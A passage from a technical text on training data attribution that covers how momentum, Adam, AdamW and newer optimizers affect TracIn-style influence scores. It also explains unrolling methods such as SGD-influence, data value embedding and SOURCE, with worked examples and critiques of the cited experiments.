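Here $G_t$ is the average gradient of the minibatch and $\beta$ is a number below 1, often 0.9. Each step shrinks the old sum by the factor $\beta$ before adding the new gradient. A gradient that enters at step $s$ therefore moves the parameters at full strength at that step, at 0.9 of its strength at the next, at 0.81 after that, and so on. If the learning rate is constant, its total effective rate is

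$$\eta\,(1+\beta+\beta^2+\dots)=\frac{\eta}{1-\beta},$$

which is ten times $\eta$ at $\beta=0.9$ and a hundred times $\eta$ at $\beta=0.99$. At $\beta=0.9$, about half of the movement comes in the first seven steps and 90% in the first 22.

To get a score, we apply the first-order expansion at every step and credit each gradient in the sum with its own part of the movement:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}_{\beta}(z,z')=\sum_{s:\,z\in B_s}\frac1b\;g_s(z)\cdot\sum_{t\ge s}\eta_t\,\beta^{\,t-s}\,g_t(z').$$

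The training gradient is the one from step $s$, when the run used the example, but the test gradient changes from step to step.

If the earlier two-step run used momentum with $\beta=0.9$, the step on A would be the same, but the step on B would also include 90% of A's gradient.

| Step | Parameters | Test loss | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on A | (0, 0) → (0.1, 0) | 2 → 1.805 | +0.20 | |
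| 2, on B | (0.1, 0) → (0.19, −0.1) | 1.805 → 1.824 | +0.171 | −0.19 |
| Sum | | 2 → 1.824 | +0.371 | −0.19 |

The credits add up to 0.181, close to the actual fall in loss of 0.176. The plain SGD formula gives A 0.20 and B −0.19, a total of 0.01. Crediting the whole second step to B would be worse, because A's leftover momentum nearly cancels the damage B does, so B would score −0.019 and look almost harmless.

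If the learning rate and the test gradient hardly change over a few dozen steps, the inner sum is about $\eta/(1-\beta)$ times the current test gradient. Momentum then multiplies every plain SGD score by about $1/(1-\beta)$, which leaves the ranking the same. An engineer can therefore usually ignore momentum when looking for the top proponents, but has to multiply the plain SGD scores by this factor, which is ten for $\beta = 0.9$, to read them as shares of the fall in loss.

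The factor isn't the same at every step, though. A gradient from the last step acts only once, at rate $\eta$. A gradient from the step just before a tenfold drop in the learning rate has a total rate of $1.9\eta$ instead of $10\eta$, because nine tenths of its effect comes after the drop. Some optimizers multiply each new gradient by $1-\beta$ as they add it to the sum, which reduces the usual total rate from $10\eta$ to $\eta$. The training code shows which version a run used.

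### Why Adam doesn't split into shares

Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradients and one of their squares:

$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,G_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,G_t^2.$$

It then makes the update

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon},\qquad \hat m_t=\frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t},\quad \hat v_t=\frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}.$$

All the operations apply to each parameter separately. The hats mark averages that have been corrected for starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Common settings are $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$.

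The factor $1/(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon)$ is Adam's *preconditioner*. It divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's typical recent size, so a parameter whose gradients are usually small moves about as far as one whose gradients are large. Including this factor in the score can turn a proponent into an opponent. If the training gradient is $(1,0.2)$ and the test gradient is $(1,-2)$, their dot product is $1-0.4=+0.6$. If the typical gradient sizes are 1 and 0.1, the preconditioner multiplies the second term by ten, and the result is $1-4=-3$.

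The SGD derivation fails for Adam partly because the update depends on past gradients, through both $m$ and $v$. The dependence through $m$ is momentum again, and we could handle it as above. (The weights in $m$ add up to 1, so the total rate stays at about $\eta$.)

The dependence through $v$ is harder to handle because it makes the update nonlinear in the current gradient. At the first step, $\hat m$ is the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is its absolute value, so Adam moves each parameter by $\eta$ against the sign of its gradient, whatever the gradient's size. Suppose a minibatch has two examples whose gradients for one parameter are 3 and −1. The average gradient is 1, so the parameter moves by $-\eta$. The first example alone would also have moved it by $-\eta$, and the second alone by $+\eta$. Under SGD, the minibatch step would equal the average of the two single-example steps, but here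 that average is zero and Adam's step is $-\eta$.

The usual way out is to freeze the preconditioner, that is, to treat $\hat v_t$ as a given set of numbers that doesn't depend on the examples in the minibatch. The update is then linear in the current gradient, and the immediate effect of example $z$ at step $t$ is

$$\frac{\eta_t}{b}\cdot\frac{1-\beta_1}{1-\beta_1^t}\,\sum_j\frac{g_{t,j}(z)\,g_{t,j}(z')}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,j}}+\epsilon},$$

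where $j$ runs over the parameters. Later in training, the middle factor is 0.1 at $\beta_1=0.9$, so only a tenth of the gradient's movement comes at the step that used it. The rest follows through $m$ over the next few dozen steps, and counting it too replaces the middle factor with about 1.

Freezing $\hat v$ is a reasonable approximation late in training, when a new minibatch contributes only about 0.1% of the weight in $\hat v$. It is a poor approximation at the first step, when the minibatch determines all of $\hat v$. It can also fail for parameters that rarely receive large gradients. If a gradient entry is 30 times its usual size, its square is 900 times larger than usual and nearly doubles $v$, so the actual step is about 27% smaller than the frozen formula gives.

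AdamW, the version of Adam that most people use for language models, also pulls every parameter towards zero at each step. This *weight decay* changes the test loss, but it doesn't come from any example in the minibatch. Even if each example's share of the fall in loss were computed exactly, the shares wouldn't add up to the total without an extra term for the decay.

### How LESS builds an Adam score

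LESS, whose checkpoints and weights came up in earlier sections, adapts TracIn to Adam. It asks how Adam would update the model if the next minibatch consisted only of example $z$. With the moments $m$ and $v$ stored at a checkpoint, this gives the update direction

$$\Gamma(z)=\frac{\big(\beta_1m+(1-\beta_1)\,g(z)\big)/(1-\beta_1^t)}{\sqrt{\big(\beta_2v+(1-\beta_2)\,g(z)^2\big)/(1-\beta_2^t)}+\epsilon}.$$

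Choosing data this way is circular, because both the gradients and the moments depend on the data that the model trained on, which is what the engineer wants to choose. Xia and colleagues break the circle with a short warm-up run on random data. The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Train the model on a random 5% of the pool, as in the section on checkpoints, using Adam and LoRA. Save the two moments along with each of the four checkpoints.
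2. At each checkpoint, compute $\Gamma(z)$ for every example in the pool and use a random projection to shrink it to 8,192 numbers. For the whole pool, the results take up 17.7 gigabytes.
3. Average the projected loss gradients of the few examples available for each subtask of the target, such as each language in TydiQA.
4. Score every pool example against every subtask, keep its highest score, and select the top 5% of the pool.

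The first two steps take nearly all the computing time, but one set of stored vectors can be reused for any number of target tasks. Selection takes less than a minute.

The score in the last step uses cosine similarity instead of the dot product:

$$\mathrm{LESS}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bar\eta_i\,\cos\!\big(g_i(z'),\,\Gamma_i(z)\big),$$

where $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in epoch $i$. The cosine corrects the bias towards short texts mentioned in the previous section. The bias arises because the gradient for an answer is the average of the gradients for its tokens. If each token's gradient were a common part $\mu$ plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the average over $n$ tokens would have a squared length of about $\|\mu\|^2+\sigma^2/n$, which is largest for short answers. Xia and colleagues doubt that the noise in neighbouring tokens is independent, but they did find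 that gradients shrink as answers get longer. So does $\Gamma$, which means that Adam's rescaling doesn't remove the problem.

Examples selected by dot product had an average length of 11 to 20, depending on the benchmark, compared with 105 in a random sample. Models trained on these short examples averaged 45.7 on the three benchmarks, slightly worse than the 46.0 for models trained on random data. Models trained on examples selected by cosine averaged 49.3.

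### What is approximate about LESS

The training run used minibatches of 128, whereas $\Gamma$ treats each candidate as a minibatch of one. Under SGD, this only drops the constant factor $1/b$, and Xia and colleagues say an analogous formula holds for Adam. That is true if the preconditioner is frozen, but $\Gamma$ also adds the candidate's own squared gradient to $v$. A single gradient is usually much larger than an average over 128. In the extreme case where gradients are pure independent noise, its squared entries would be 128 times as large, which late in a long run would raise $v$ by 13% and shrink $\Gamma$ by about 6%. The cosine is unaffected by shrinkage that is the same for every parameter, so this error is probably minor.

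Including momentum in $\Gamma$ is stranger, because the term $\beta_1m$ comes from earlier minibatches and is the same for every candidate. In a dot product with a frozen preconditioner, it would add the same amount to every score and leave the ranking unchanged, but in a cosine it can change the ranking.

Including momentum in the update direction makes the cosine depend on the length of a candidate's gradient, which the cosine was meant to prevent. Suppose the stored momentum is $(1,0)$, the test gradient is $(0,1)$, and the preconditioner is 1 for both parameters. Candidate X has the gradient $(0,10)$ and candidate Y has $(0,1)$. Both point along the test gradient, so without momentum both have a cosine of 1. With $\beta_1=0.9$, and leaving out the bias correction, which doesn't affect a cosine, X's update direction is $(0.9,1)$ and Y's is $(0.9,0.1)$. Their cosines with the test gradient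 are 0.74 and 0.11. A candidate with zero gradient gets the cosine between the test gradient and the momentum, even though the model would learn nothing from it.

This matters less when single gradients are much longer than the average stored in $m$, as they usually are. It could still help explain why no example in the pool had a negative score for MMLU, because if the stored momentum already points towards the target task, it raises every candidate's score.

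### Results of LESS, with and without the Adam correction

The main claim for LESS is that training on the selected 5% of the data often beats training on all of it. The table gives averages over the three benchmarks.

| Model | Random 5% | LESS 5% | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 46.0 | 49.3 | 49.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 51.1 | 53.1 | 53.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.1 | 59.4 | 57.0 |

LESS did better than random selection for all three models. It beat the full pool in five of the nine model-benchmark comparisons, three of them with Mistral-7B, for which a random 5% also did as well as the full pool. For the two Llama models, LESS roughly matched the full pool with a twentieth of the data. That is still useful, since methods that need less compute did not match the full pool. BM25, a standard search formula used here to choose data by shared words, gave Llama-2-7B an average of 46.7.

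To find out how much of this comes from the Adam correction, Xia and colleagues repeated the selection with the SGD form of the score and with the sign of the gradient in place of $\Gamma$. The sign is a reasonable substitute because Adam's first steps depend on little else, and earlier theoretical work suggested that this might remain true throughout fine-tuning. In this comparison, the warm-up run used the whole pool instead of 5% of it.

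| Score | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 | 46.0 |
| Sign of the gradient | 49.7 | 54.8 | 39.0 | 47.8 |
| SGD form | 50.9 | 58.1 | 40.0 | 49.7 |
| Adam form | 51.6 | 57.9 | 41.9 | 50.5 |

The SGD form gained 3.7 points over random selection and the Adam form gained 4.5, though the SGD form was slightly ahead on TydiQA. The 0.8-point difference may not be reliable, because this table has only one number per cell, and single benchmark results for Llama-2-7B in the main experiments had standard deviations of up to 0.7 across random seeds. Replacing the dot product with the cosine made a larger difference of 3.6 points.

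The table also helps explain why scoring the pool with the original Llama-2-7B gave an average of only 46.2 (see the section on checkpoints). Most of the shortfall probably comes from using a model that had not yet started instruction tuning. The SGD formula may have contributed, but in the table it lowers the average by less than a point after warm-up.

### Adam scores during training

Ding and colleagues extended In-Run Data Shapley, which scores the examples in each minibatch while the model trains, from SGD to Adam. Their method fixes the optimizer's state at the start of each step, so every subset of the minibatch meets the same $m_{t-1}$ and $v_{t-1}$. To deal with the denominator, they linearise it around its previous value $A=\sqrt{\hat v_{t-1}}+\epsilon$:

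$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}\approx\frac1A-\frac{1-\beta_2}{1-\beta_2^t}\cdot\frac{g_t(z)^2}{2A^3}.$$

They then multiply this by $\hat m_t$ and drop every term that contains the square or a higher power of $g_t(z)$. That removes the correction they have just derived, so the final score has a frozen denominator after all. With the sign reversed so that proponents are positive, it is

$$\eta_t\,\frac{g_t(z')}{A}\cdot\left(\frac{\beta_1}{1-\beta_1^t}\,m_{t-1}+\frac{1-\beta_1}{1-\beta_1^t}\,g_t(z)\right).$$

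The $m_{t-1}$ term is again the same for every example in the minibatch, so it can't change the ranking within a step. It does change the totals over a run, because an example gains credit for being in a minibatch when the existing momentum happened to help. The existing momentum acts whether or not $z$ is in the minibatch, so a strict Shapley calculation would cancel this term.

The remaining term requires the dot product of $g_t(z)$ with a test gradient divided by $A$. The ghost dot product for SGD multiplied $a\cdot a'$ by $\delta\cdot\delta'$, but this no longer works because the divided test gradient doesn't factor into activations and errors. We can still avoid building a gradient for each training example. If $M$ is the matrix of the divided test gradient for one layer, an example's term for that layer is $\delta\cdot(Ma)$, summed over the tokens for text. Multiplying the activations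 by $M$ takes about as much computation as another forward pass through the layer.

Ding and colleagues timed their implementation on GPT-2 small with minibatches of 16 passages. Training processed 87.9 passages a second when it also computed scores, compared with 92.4 without them, and used practically the same amount of memory. Computing a separate Adam update for every example slowed training to 25.6 passages a second and used two and a half times the memory.

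### How well the one-step scores match

Ding and colleagues tested the scores' accuracy by making one-step Adam updates and comparing the resulting changes in loss with the scores. The Pearson correlation was 0.999 for the Adam form and 0.84 for the SGD form. The 0.84 figure is the one reported with the experiment, but the paper's introduction gives 0.74 and its abstract gives 0.11. The 0.11 figure probably belongs to a different comparison, between separate runs trained with SGD and with Adam.

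The 0.999 is for the full formula, without the simplifications that make the scores fast to compute. The fast scores correlated at 0.98 with the full ones, but at only 0.75 during the first ten steps of training. This fits the explanation above, since the current minibatch contributes much of $\hat v$ at the start.

These tests cover a single step. They show that the Adam form describes what an Adam step does, which its derivation nearly guarantees. They don't show the effect of removing an example and retraining the model. They also leave out most of momentum's effect, because at $\beta_1=0.9$ about 90% of a gradient's direct movement comes after the measured step.

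Ding and colleagues retrained models on random subsets of the data to estimate Shapley values under each optimizer. The two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06, which they take as proof that an example's value depends on the optimizer. That may well be true, but such estimates are noisy, and two sets from the same optimizer could also disagree. The right baseline would be the agreement between repeated Adam estimates.

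Their test on removing data is harder to interpret than they suggest. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews, then removed the lowest-scoring 10%, 20% or 30% of the training sentences and trained it again. When they trained with AdamW and used Adam scores, accuracy was 1.7, 0.35 and 0.8 points higher than after removing the same number of sentences at random. When they trained with SGD and used SGD scores, the gains over random removal were 2.6, 5.2 and 3.6 points. The SGD-trained models were less accurate overall, but that comes from training this model with SGD. They never used both kinds of score on the same AdamW-trained model, so the test isn't evidence that Adam scores are better for choosing which sentences to remove.

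The Adam scores look better in a search test. The researchers took passages from the training data of a small GPT-2 model, had another language model rewrite them, and ranked about a thousand training passages by their influence on the loss of each rewrite. For close paraphrases, the original passage had an average rank of 7 with the Adam form and 150 with the SGD form. BM25 did better still, with an average rank of 1.4, but for heavier rewrites its average was 170, compared with 97 for the Adam form. Finding the source is a plausible but indirect check on the scores, because the original passage isn't necessarily the one that did most to lower the loss on the rewrite.

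### What to save for later scoring

Computing Adam scores after training requires the optimizer's moments as well as the parameters. Saving the moments triples the size of a GPT-2 small checkpoint, from 0.5 to 1.5 gigabytes. Developers often release models without them, as with Llama-2-7B.

Compressed gradients raise a further problem, which Liu and colleagues had to solve for their attribution library dattri-LLM. Adam's rescaling divides each entry of a gradient by that entry's typical size, which can't be done after a random projection has mixed the entries. Suppose the typical sizes are 1 and 0.1, and the projection adds the two entries. The gradients $(1,1)$ and $(2,0)$ both project to 2. If they are rescaled first, they become $(1,10)$ and $(2,0)$, which project to 11 and 2. Rescaling after projection can't recover this difference, because both stored values are 2.

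The library therefore applies Adam's update rule during training, while the moments for that step are in memory. To save space, it can keep a random subset of gradient entries instead of a projection, because each entry still corresponds to one parameter.

With a frozen preconditioner there is a simpler option, because it doesn't matter which of the two gradients in a dot product gets divided. An engineer can leave the training gradients as they are, divide the test gradient by $\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon$ at each checkpoint, and then project both. Applied to TracInCP with the interval weights $\bar W_i$, this gives

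$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bar W_i\;g_{t_i}(z)\cdot\frac{g_{t_i}(z')}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t_i}}+\epsilon}.$$

The extra work is one division per test gradient and checkpoint. Unlike $\Gamma$, this score contains no momentum from other examples.

### Lion, Muon and other optimizers

In *OptiSelect*, Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026) derived scores for several newer optimizers and used them to choose data during training. At each step, their program draws twice as many passages as it needs, scores them against examples of the target tasks, and trains on half of them. Passages with higher scores are more likely to be chosen, and the scores include a penalty for resembling other passages in the selection.

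For each optimizer, the table gives the direction that replaces the plain gradient $g$. The last two columns, for models with 124 million and 720 million parameters, show how much the selection lowered the loss on the target tasks compared with ordinary training for the same number of steps.

| Optimizer | Direction used for scoring | Gain, 124M | Gain, 720M |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | $g/(\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon)$ | 0.119 | 0.104 |
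| AdEMAMix (adds a second, slower momentum) | The same, with its own $\hat v$ | 0.135 | 0.096 |
| Sophia (divides by estimated curvature $h$) | $g/\max(\gamma h,\epsilon)$ | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| Lion (uses only the sign of each entry) | $g$ times the sign of the stored momentum | 0.018 | −0.004 |
| Muon (works on whole weight matrices) | $g\,(P^{\top}P+\epsilon I)^{-1/2}$ | −0.015 | 0.049 |

Lion's update is nonlinear and divides poorly into shares for individual examples. It moves each parameter by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of $\beta_1m+(1-\beta_1)g$. At $\beta_1=0.9$, a new gradient entry changes that sign only if it opposes the stored momentum and is more than nine times as large. Most examples change few signs or none, so their exact scores are nearly identical and of little use for ranking. Fan and colleagues avoid this by using the signs of the stored momentum as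 fixed weights, which gives every example a different score but no longer describes Lion's actual update.

Muon takes each layer's momentum matrix $P$ and makes all its singular values roughly equal to 1. These values measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. An example that changes only the singular values of $P$ therefore has no first-order effect on an ideal Muon update. The exact linear approximation gives such examples no credit, but the experiments used the simpler formula in the table, which needs less compute and does give them credit.

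Fan and colleagues also used one optimizer's scoring rule to choose data for models trained with another. The AdamW rule chose the best data for models trained with AdamW and, by a clear margin, for those trained with Muon, where even the plain SGD rule did better than Muon's own. So the score that matches the optimizer isn't always the best for choosing data, although this result may be due to the rough Muon formula. The researchers ran each setting only once, with models of at most 720 million parameters. The selection also computes gradients for twice as many passages as the model trains on, and ordinary training on that larger number of passages gave better results with all five optimizers.

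### Why the correction matters more in some tests than in others

The Adam form raised the correlation with one-step loss changes from 0.84 to 0.999, but it added less than a point to the benchmark average in the LESS experiment. Both results are possible because a selection can change a lot without getting much better or worse. If two sets of normally distributed scores have a correlation of 0.84, they share only a little over half of their top 5%. But a pool of 270,000 examples contains many that have similar effects on the model, so the examples swapped in may be almost as useful as the ones they replace.

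Benchmarks are also a rough measure of the scores' accuracy (see the section on checkpoints). Xia and colleagues found training runs in which the loss on the target examples did not track the share of correct answers.

The LESS comparison may also understate what a proper correction could achieve, since its Adam form contains momentum from other examples and treats each candidate as a whole minibatch. Xia and colleagues thought these approximations might make the Adam form less accurate than the simpler SGD form. Also, the preconditioner can change a ranking only if typical gradient sizes differ between parameters. LESS used LoRA and trained only 2% as many parameters as Llama-2-7B contains. If the gradients of those trained parameters were similar in size, the two forms would give similar rankings. Plotting the stored values of $\hat v$ would show whether they were.

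A cleaner test would take one Adam-trained model, score the same examples at the same checkpoints with both formulas, and compare the rankings with the effects of removing those examples. Liu and colleagues came close to this when they removed single passages from a GPT-2 training run and replayed it. A related method called AdamW-influence, which also tracks how later steps change an example's effect, reached a Spearman correlation of 0.845 with the measured effects. But they didn't test TracIn or LESS, so their result can't separate the benefit of the Adam correction from the benefit of tracking later steps.

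## How later training steps change an example's effect

TracIn adds up the effects of training steps as if they were independent, but a change at one step also changes the parameters that every later step starts from. Later steps can therefore cancel most of the effect of a step on $z$, or amplify it. Accounting for this requires following the change through all the later steps to the end of training, which researchers call *unrolling*.

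### Following a removed example to the end

Hara and colleagues compare the actual run with an imagined one. The imagined run starts from the same parameters and uses the same minibatches in the same order, but skips $z$. Suppose the actual run uses $z$ only once, at step $t$. The two runs are identical until then. At step $t$ the imagined run misses the share of the update that came from $z$, which displaces its parameters by

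$$d_{t+1}=\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,g_t(z).$$

At each later step $s$, both runs use the same minibatch but start from different parameters. Let $H_s$ be the Hessian of the average loss on that minibatch. (In earlier sections, $H$ was the Hessian of the test loss.) A displacement of $d_s$ changes the minibatch's gradient by about $H_sd_s$, and SGD subtracts $\eta_s$ times the gradient, so

$$d_{s+1}\approx d_s-\eta_sH_sd_s=(I-\eta_sH_s)\,d_s,$$

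where $I$ is the identity matrix. Repeating this up to the last step gives the final displacement. Its dot product with the final test gradient approximates the change in the final test loss:

$$\ell(w'_T,z')-\ell(w_T,z')\;\approx\;g_T(z')\cdot(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\,\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,g_t(z).$$

A positive value means the test loss would be higher without $z$, so the sign agrees with TracIn's. Hara and colleagues call the displacement *SGD-influence*, and later papers also use the name for this score. The exact quantity on the left is the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect (TSLOO), which can be measured by removing $z$ from one step and replaying the rest of the run. Both runs start from the same random initialization and use the same data order, so TSLOO avoids much of the noise in ordinary leave-one-out effects, but it describes only one run.

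Two changes turn this formula into a TracIn term. The first replaces every factor $I-\eta_sH_s$ with $I$, which assumes that later steps leave the displacement unchanged. The second replaces the final test gradient $g_T(z')$ with $g_t(z')$, the test gradient at the step that used $z$. The result is $\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,g_t(z)\cdot g_t(z')$. TracIn therefore measures how the step changed the test loss at the time, while SGD-influence estimates how much of that change remains at the end of training.

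Garima and colleagues thought Hara and colleagues' use of the Hessian might help compute ideal TracIn, but considered it less relevant to their problem because ideal TracIn is impractical.

### Twenty-one copies of one example

We can see the size of the omission in the one-parameter model with loss $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, whose curvature is 1 everywhere. Training starts at $w=0$ and takes one step on each of 21 identical examples, with a learning rate of 0.1. The test example is identical to them.

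The first step moves $w$ from 0 to 0.1. A run that skips this step is 0.1 behind, and each of the 20 later steps shrinks the gap by a tenth, because the run further from 1 has the larger gradient and takes larger steps. At the end the gap is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of its original size, but TracIn still credits the first step in full.

| Copies | Per-step TracIn | SGD-influence | Actual rise in final loss if removed |
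|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.100 | 0.0013 | 0.0014 |
| Last | 0.0015 | 0.0013 | 0.0014 |
| All 21 (scores added up) | 0.520 | 0.028 | 0.494 |

TracIn's score for the first copy is about 70 times the effect of removing it, partly because only 12% of the displacement remained at the end of training. The test gradient also shrank to 11% of its initial size, so the same displacement changes the test loss less at the end.

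SGD-influence gives every copy the same score. An early copy has a larger gradient than a late one, but more steps follow it and shrink its effect, and here the two differences cancel exactly. Equal scores are correct for predicting the effect of removing one copy, because the run takes the same 20 steps whichever copy is removed.

Later steps can also leave a displacement unchanged or make it grow. In the two-step run from the earlier sections, B's gradient doesn't depend on the parameter that A moved, so the step on B doesn't change A's displacement. Where the training loss curves downward, each step multiplies the displacement by a factor greater than 1. With a curvature of −0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, twenty steps multiply it by $1.05^{20}$, or about 2.7.

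The loss curves more sharply in some directions than in others, so later steps can change how examples rank as well as the sizes of their effects. Suppose a training step on one example lowers the test loss by 1 through a direction with curvature 1 and raises it by 0.5 through a direction with curvature 0.01. The example's TracIn score is +0.5, which makes it a proponent. After 20 more steps at a learning rate of 0.1, 12% of the first effect and 98% of the second remain. If the test gradient hasn't changed, the total is now about −0.37, which makes the example an opponent.

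### Whether removal is the right question

The copies are also the best argument for TracIn. Garima and colleagues say that asking what would happen if an example were removed is the worse question when a dataset contains copies or near copies, because deleting one probably changes nothing even though together they matter. In the example above, the 21 separate removal effects add up to 0.03, while training lowered the test loss by 0.494. Scores based on single removals would leave 94% of that fall unexplained. If payments were based on those scores, the writer of a widely copied text would earn almost nothing.

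But people often use attribution scores to decide what to remove. Hara and colleagues wanted to find training examples whose deletion makes a model more accurate. A developer who has to make a model "unlearn" a document, perhaps because its owner has withdrawn permission, needs to know what the model would be like without it. An engineer who suspects that a mislabelled image causes an error wants to know whether deleting the image would fix the error. If the dataset holds twenty similar images with the same wrong label, the first one could have a high TracIn score even though deleting it alone would not fix the error.

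Neither kind of score predicts the effect of removing a group of examples well. Removing ten of the 21 copies raises the final loss by 0.043. Their SGD-influence scores add up to 0.013, because each one estimates the effect of removing a single copy while the others stay. Their TracIn scores add up to between 0.05 and 0.46, depending on which ten are removed. TracIn's total for the copies is sensible, but the first copy's score is almost 70 times the last one's. Garima and colleagues argue convincingly against measuring influence by deleting one example at a time, but they don't show that TracIn divides influence correctly among examples.

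Which score is better therefore depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to delete a training example needs an estimate of the effect of deleting it, preferably together with its near copies.

### Retracing the whole run

To compute SGD-influence, Hara and colleagues work backwards:

1. During training, save the parameters, the learning rate and the list of examples in the minibatch at every step.
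2. After training, set a vector $u$ to the final test gradient.
3. Go back through the steps. At each one, add $\frac{\eta_s}{b}\,u\cdot g_s(z)$ to the score of every example in the minibatch, then replace $u$ with $u-\eta_sH_su$.

At every step, $u$ is the gradient of the *final* test loss with respect to the parameters just after that step. One pass scores the whole training set for one test example. The program computes $H_su$ by differentiating a dot product of gradients, without building the Hessian.

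Hara and colleagues tested the scores on training sets of 200 examples, small enough that they could retrain the model without each one. For logistic regression, the average Kendall's tau between the estimated and actual effects was 0.93 to 0.95 on three datasets, compared with 0.70 to 0.85 for influence functions. For small neural networks, it was 0.45 to 0.75, compared with 0.27 to 0.54 for influence functions.

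They also removed images with harmful scores from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Removing between 10 and 100 images significantly lowered the error rate on both datasets. A version that retraced only the last of 20 epochs, which takes less compute, did about as well. But in the main experiment they also left the images out only during the last epoch of retraining, the one case where retracing just that epoch misses nothing.

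Exact unrolling needs a copy of the parameters from every training step, so it doesn't scale. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), Bae, Lin and colleagues wrote that the largest model they knew it had been used on had 300,000 parameters.

Training for several epochs adds another error. Hara and colleagues sum one term for each visit to $z$, but a run without $z$ would reach the second visit at different parameters, where $z$'s gradient would also be different. If the one-parameter model trains on a single example twice, it ends at $w=0.19$, so removing both visits displaces it by 0.19, while the two terms add up to 0.18. After 20 visits, the displacement is 0.88 and the terms add up to only 0.27. The error is much smaller when $z$ is one of many examples in a minibatch, but it compounds over the epochs. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*,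 Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) say that accumulative SGD-influence (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) handles this compounding under SGD. They also mention MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) present as near-optimal, but leave it out of their error analysis.

### Data value embedding

Wang and colleagues apply the product to the training gradient instead of the test gradient. The result is a vector for each training example, its *data value embedding*:

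$$e_t(z)=\eta_t\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\,g_t(z).$$

(The learning rate includes the factor $1/b$, and the Hessians are sums over the minibatch.) These vectors don't depend on the test example. To explain a new prediction, an engineer computes one gradient at the finished model and takes its dot product with the stored vectors.

To avoid computing Hessians, Wang and colleagues replace each one with a sum of products of gradients, $\sum g_s(z_j)\,g_s(z_j)^{\top}$. The embedding then becomes

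$$e_t(z)=\eta_t\,g_t(z)-\eta_t\sum_{s>t}\;\sum_{z_j\in B_s}\big(g_s(z_j)\cdot g_t(z)\big)\,e_s(z_j).$$

TracIn uses only the first term. Each later example subtracts some of its own embedding from it, in proportion to how well its gradient matches that of $z$. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early text about quantum computing, which has less influence on the final model if many similar texts follow.

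The replacement for the Hessian works best when the model's probabilities match how often each label occurs. It can fail on a classifier that has memorised its training labels. If a binary classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the curvature with respect to its output is about 0.0099, but the squared gradient is only 0.0001, so the formula would miss most of the shrinking.

The calculation runs backwards from the last step, using compressed gradients saved during training. For Pythia-410M, it processed 668 examples a second, compared with 42 for a fast implementation of influence functions that had to recompute every training gradient. On a small MNIST network trained with SGD, Wang and colleagues measured the effect of removing an example from one epoch and from all three. The scores had a high rank correlation with the measured effects in both cases.

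In the Pythia run, which covered 1% of the Pile, an example's influence on the final model depended strongly on when it appeared in training, even after dividing by the learning rate. Examples from the very start had a lasting effect. Influence dropped sharply for the examples after them, then rose gradually for those towards the end. Wang and colleagues attribute the low influence of the middle examples to later data that taught the model similar things. They distinguish this from forgetting, because an example loses the most influence when later examples resemble it.

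The pattern was tested by choosing better training data at different points in training. Selecting data only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as selecting it throughout. This result supports the timing but not the individual scores, because the data was selected using the similarity between gradients, not the embeddings. The formula assumes SGD, as In-Run Data Shapley does.

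### SOURCE

Bae and colleagues approximate the product from a few checkpoints. Their method, SOURCE, divides the run into segments and treats the learning rate, the average gradient and the average Hessian as constant within each. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, a segment of $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ then multiplies any earlier displacement by

$$(1-\eta\sigma)^K\approx e^{-\eta K\sigma}.$$

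For the 20 later copies, this gives $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%, close to the exact 12%. Displacements fade within a segment in directions of high curvature but persist in flat ones.

An example's own gradient also fades between its visit and the end of the segment. Averaged over the steps at which the visit could have happened, and leaving out a factor of $1/n$, its weight is

$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

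This formula places TracIn and influence functions on one scale. In a flat direction the weight is close to $\eta K$, which is also the weight that TracInCP gives the interval in every direction. In a direction of high curvature it is close to $1/\sigma$, the weight that influence functions use everywhere. For 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, TracInCP's weight is 10 whatever the curvature. SOURCE's weight is 1.0 at a curvature of 1 and 9.5 at a curvature of 0.01. Influence functions, which assume that training has fully converged, would use 1 and 100. (In practice they add a small constant to the curvature, and Bae and colleagues' analysis suggests $1/(\eta K)$ for it.)

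SOURCE doesn't need a record of the minibatches, because it averages over the steps at which training could have used the example. It also works for models trained in stages. To score a pretraining document, it multiplies the document's effect at the end of pretraining by a factor for how much that effect fades during fine-tuning. SOURCE has to estimate the curvature at every checkpoint. With the six checkpoints that Bae and colleagues used, it takes about six times as much computation as influence functions that estimate curvature the same way.

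An older method, Hydra, avoids this computation by setting all the Hessians to zero while keeping the final test gradient. It would give the first of the 21 copies a score of 0.011, still about eight times the actual effect. Bae and colleagues report that approximating the Hessian accurately was important for good results in their experiments.

### Unrolling AdamW

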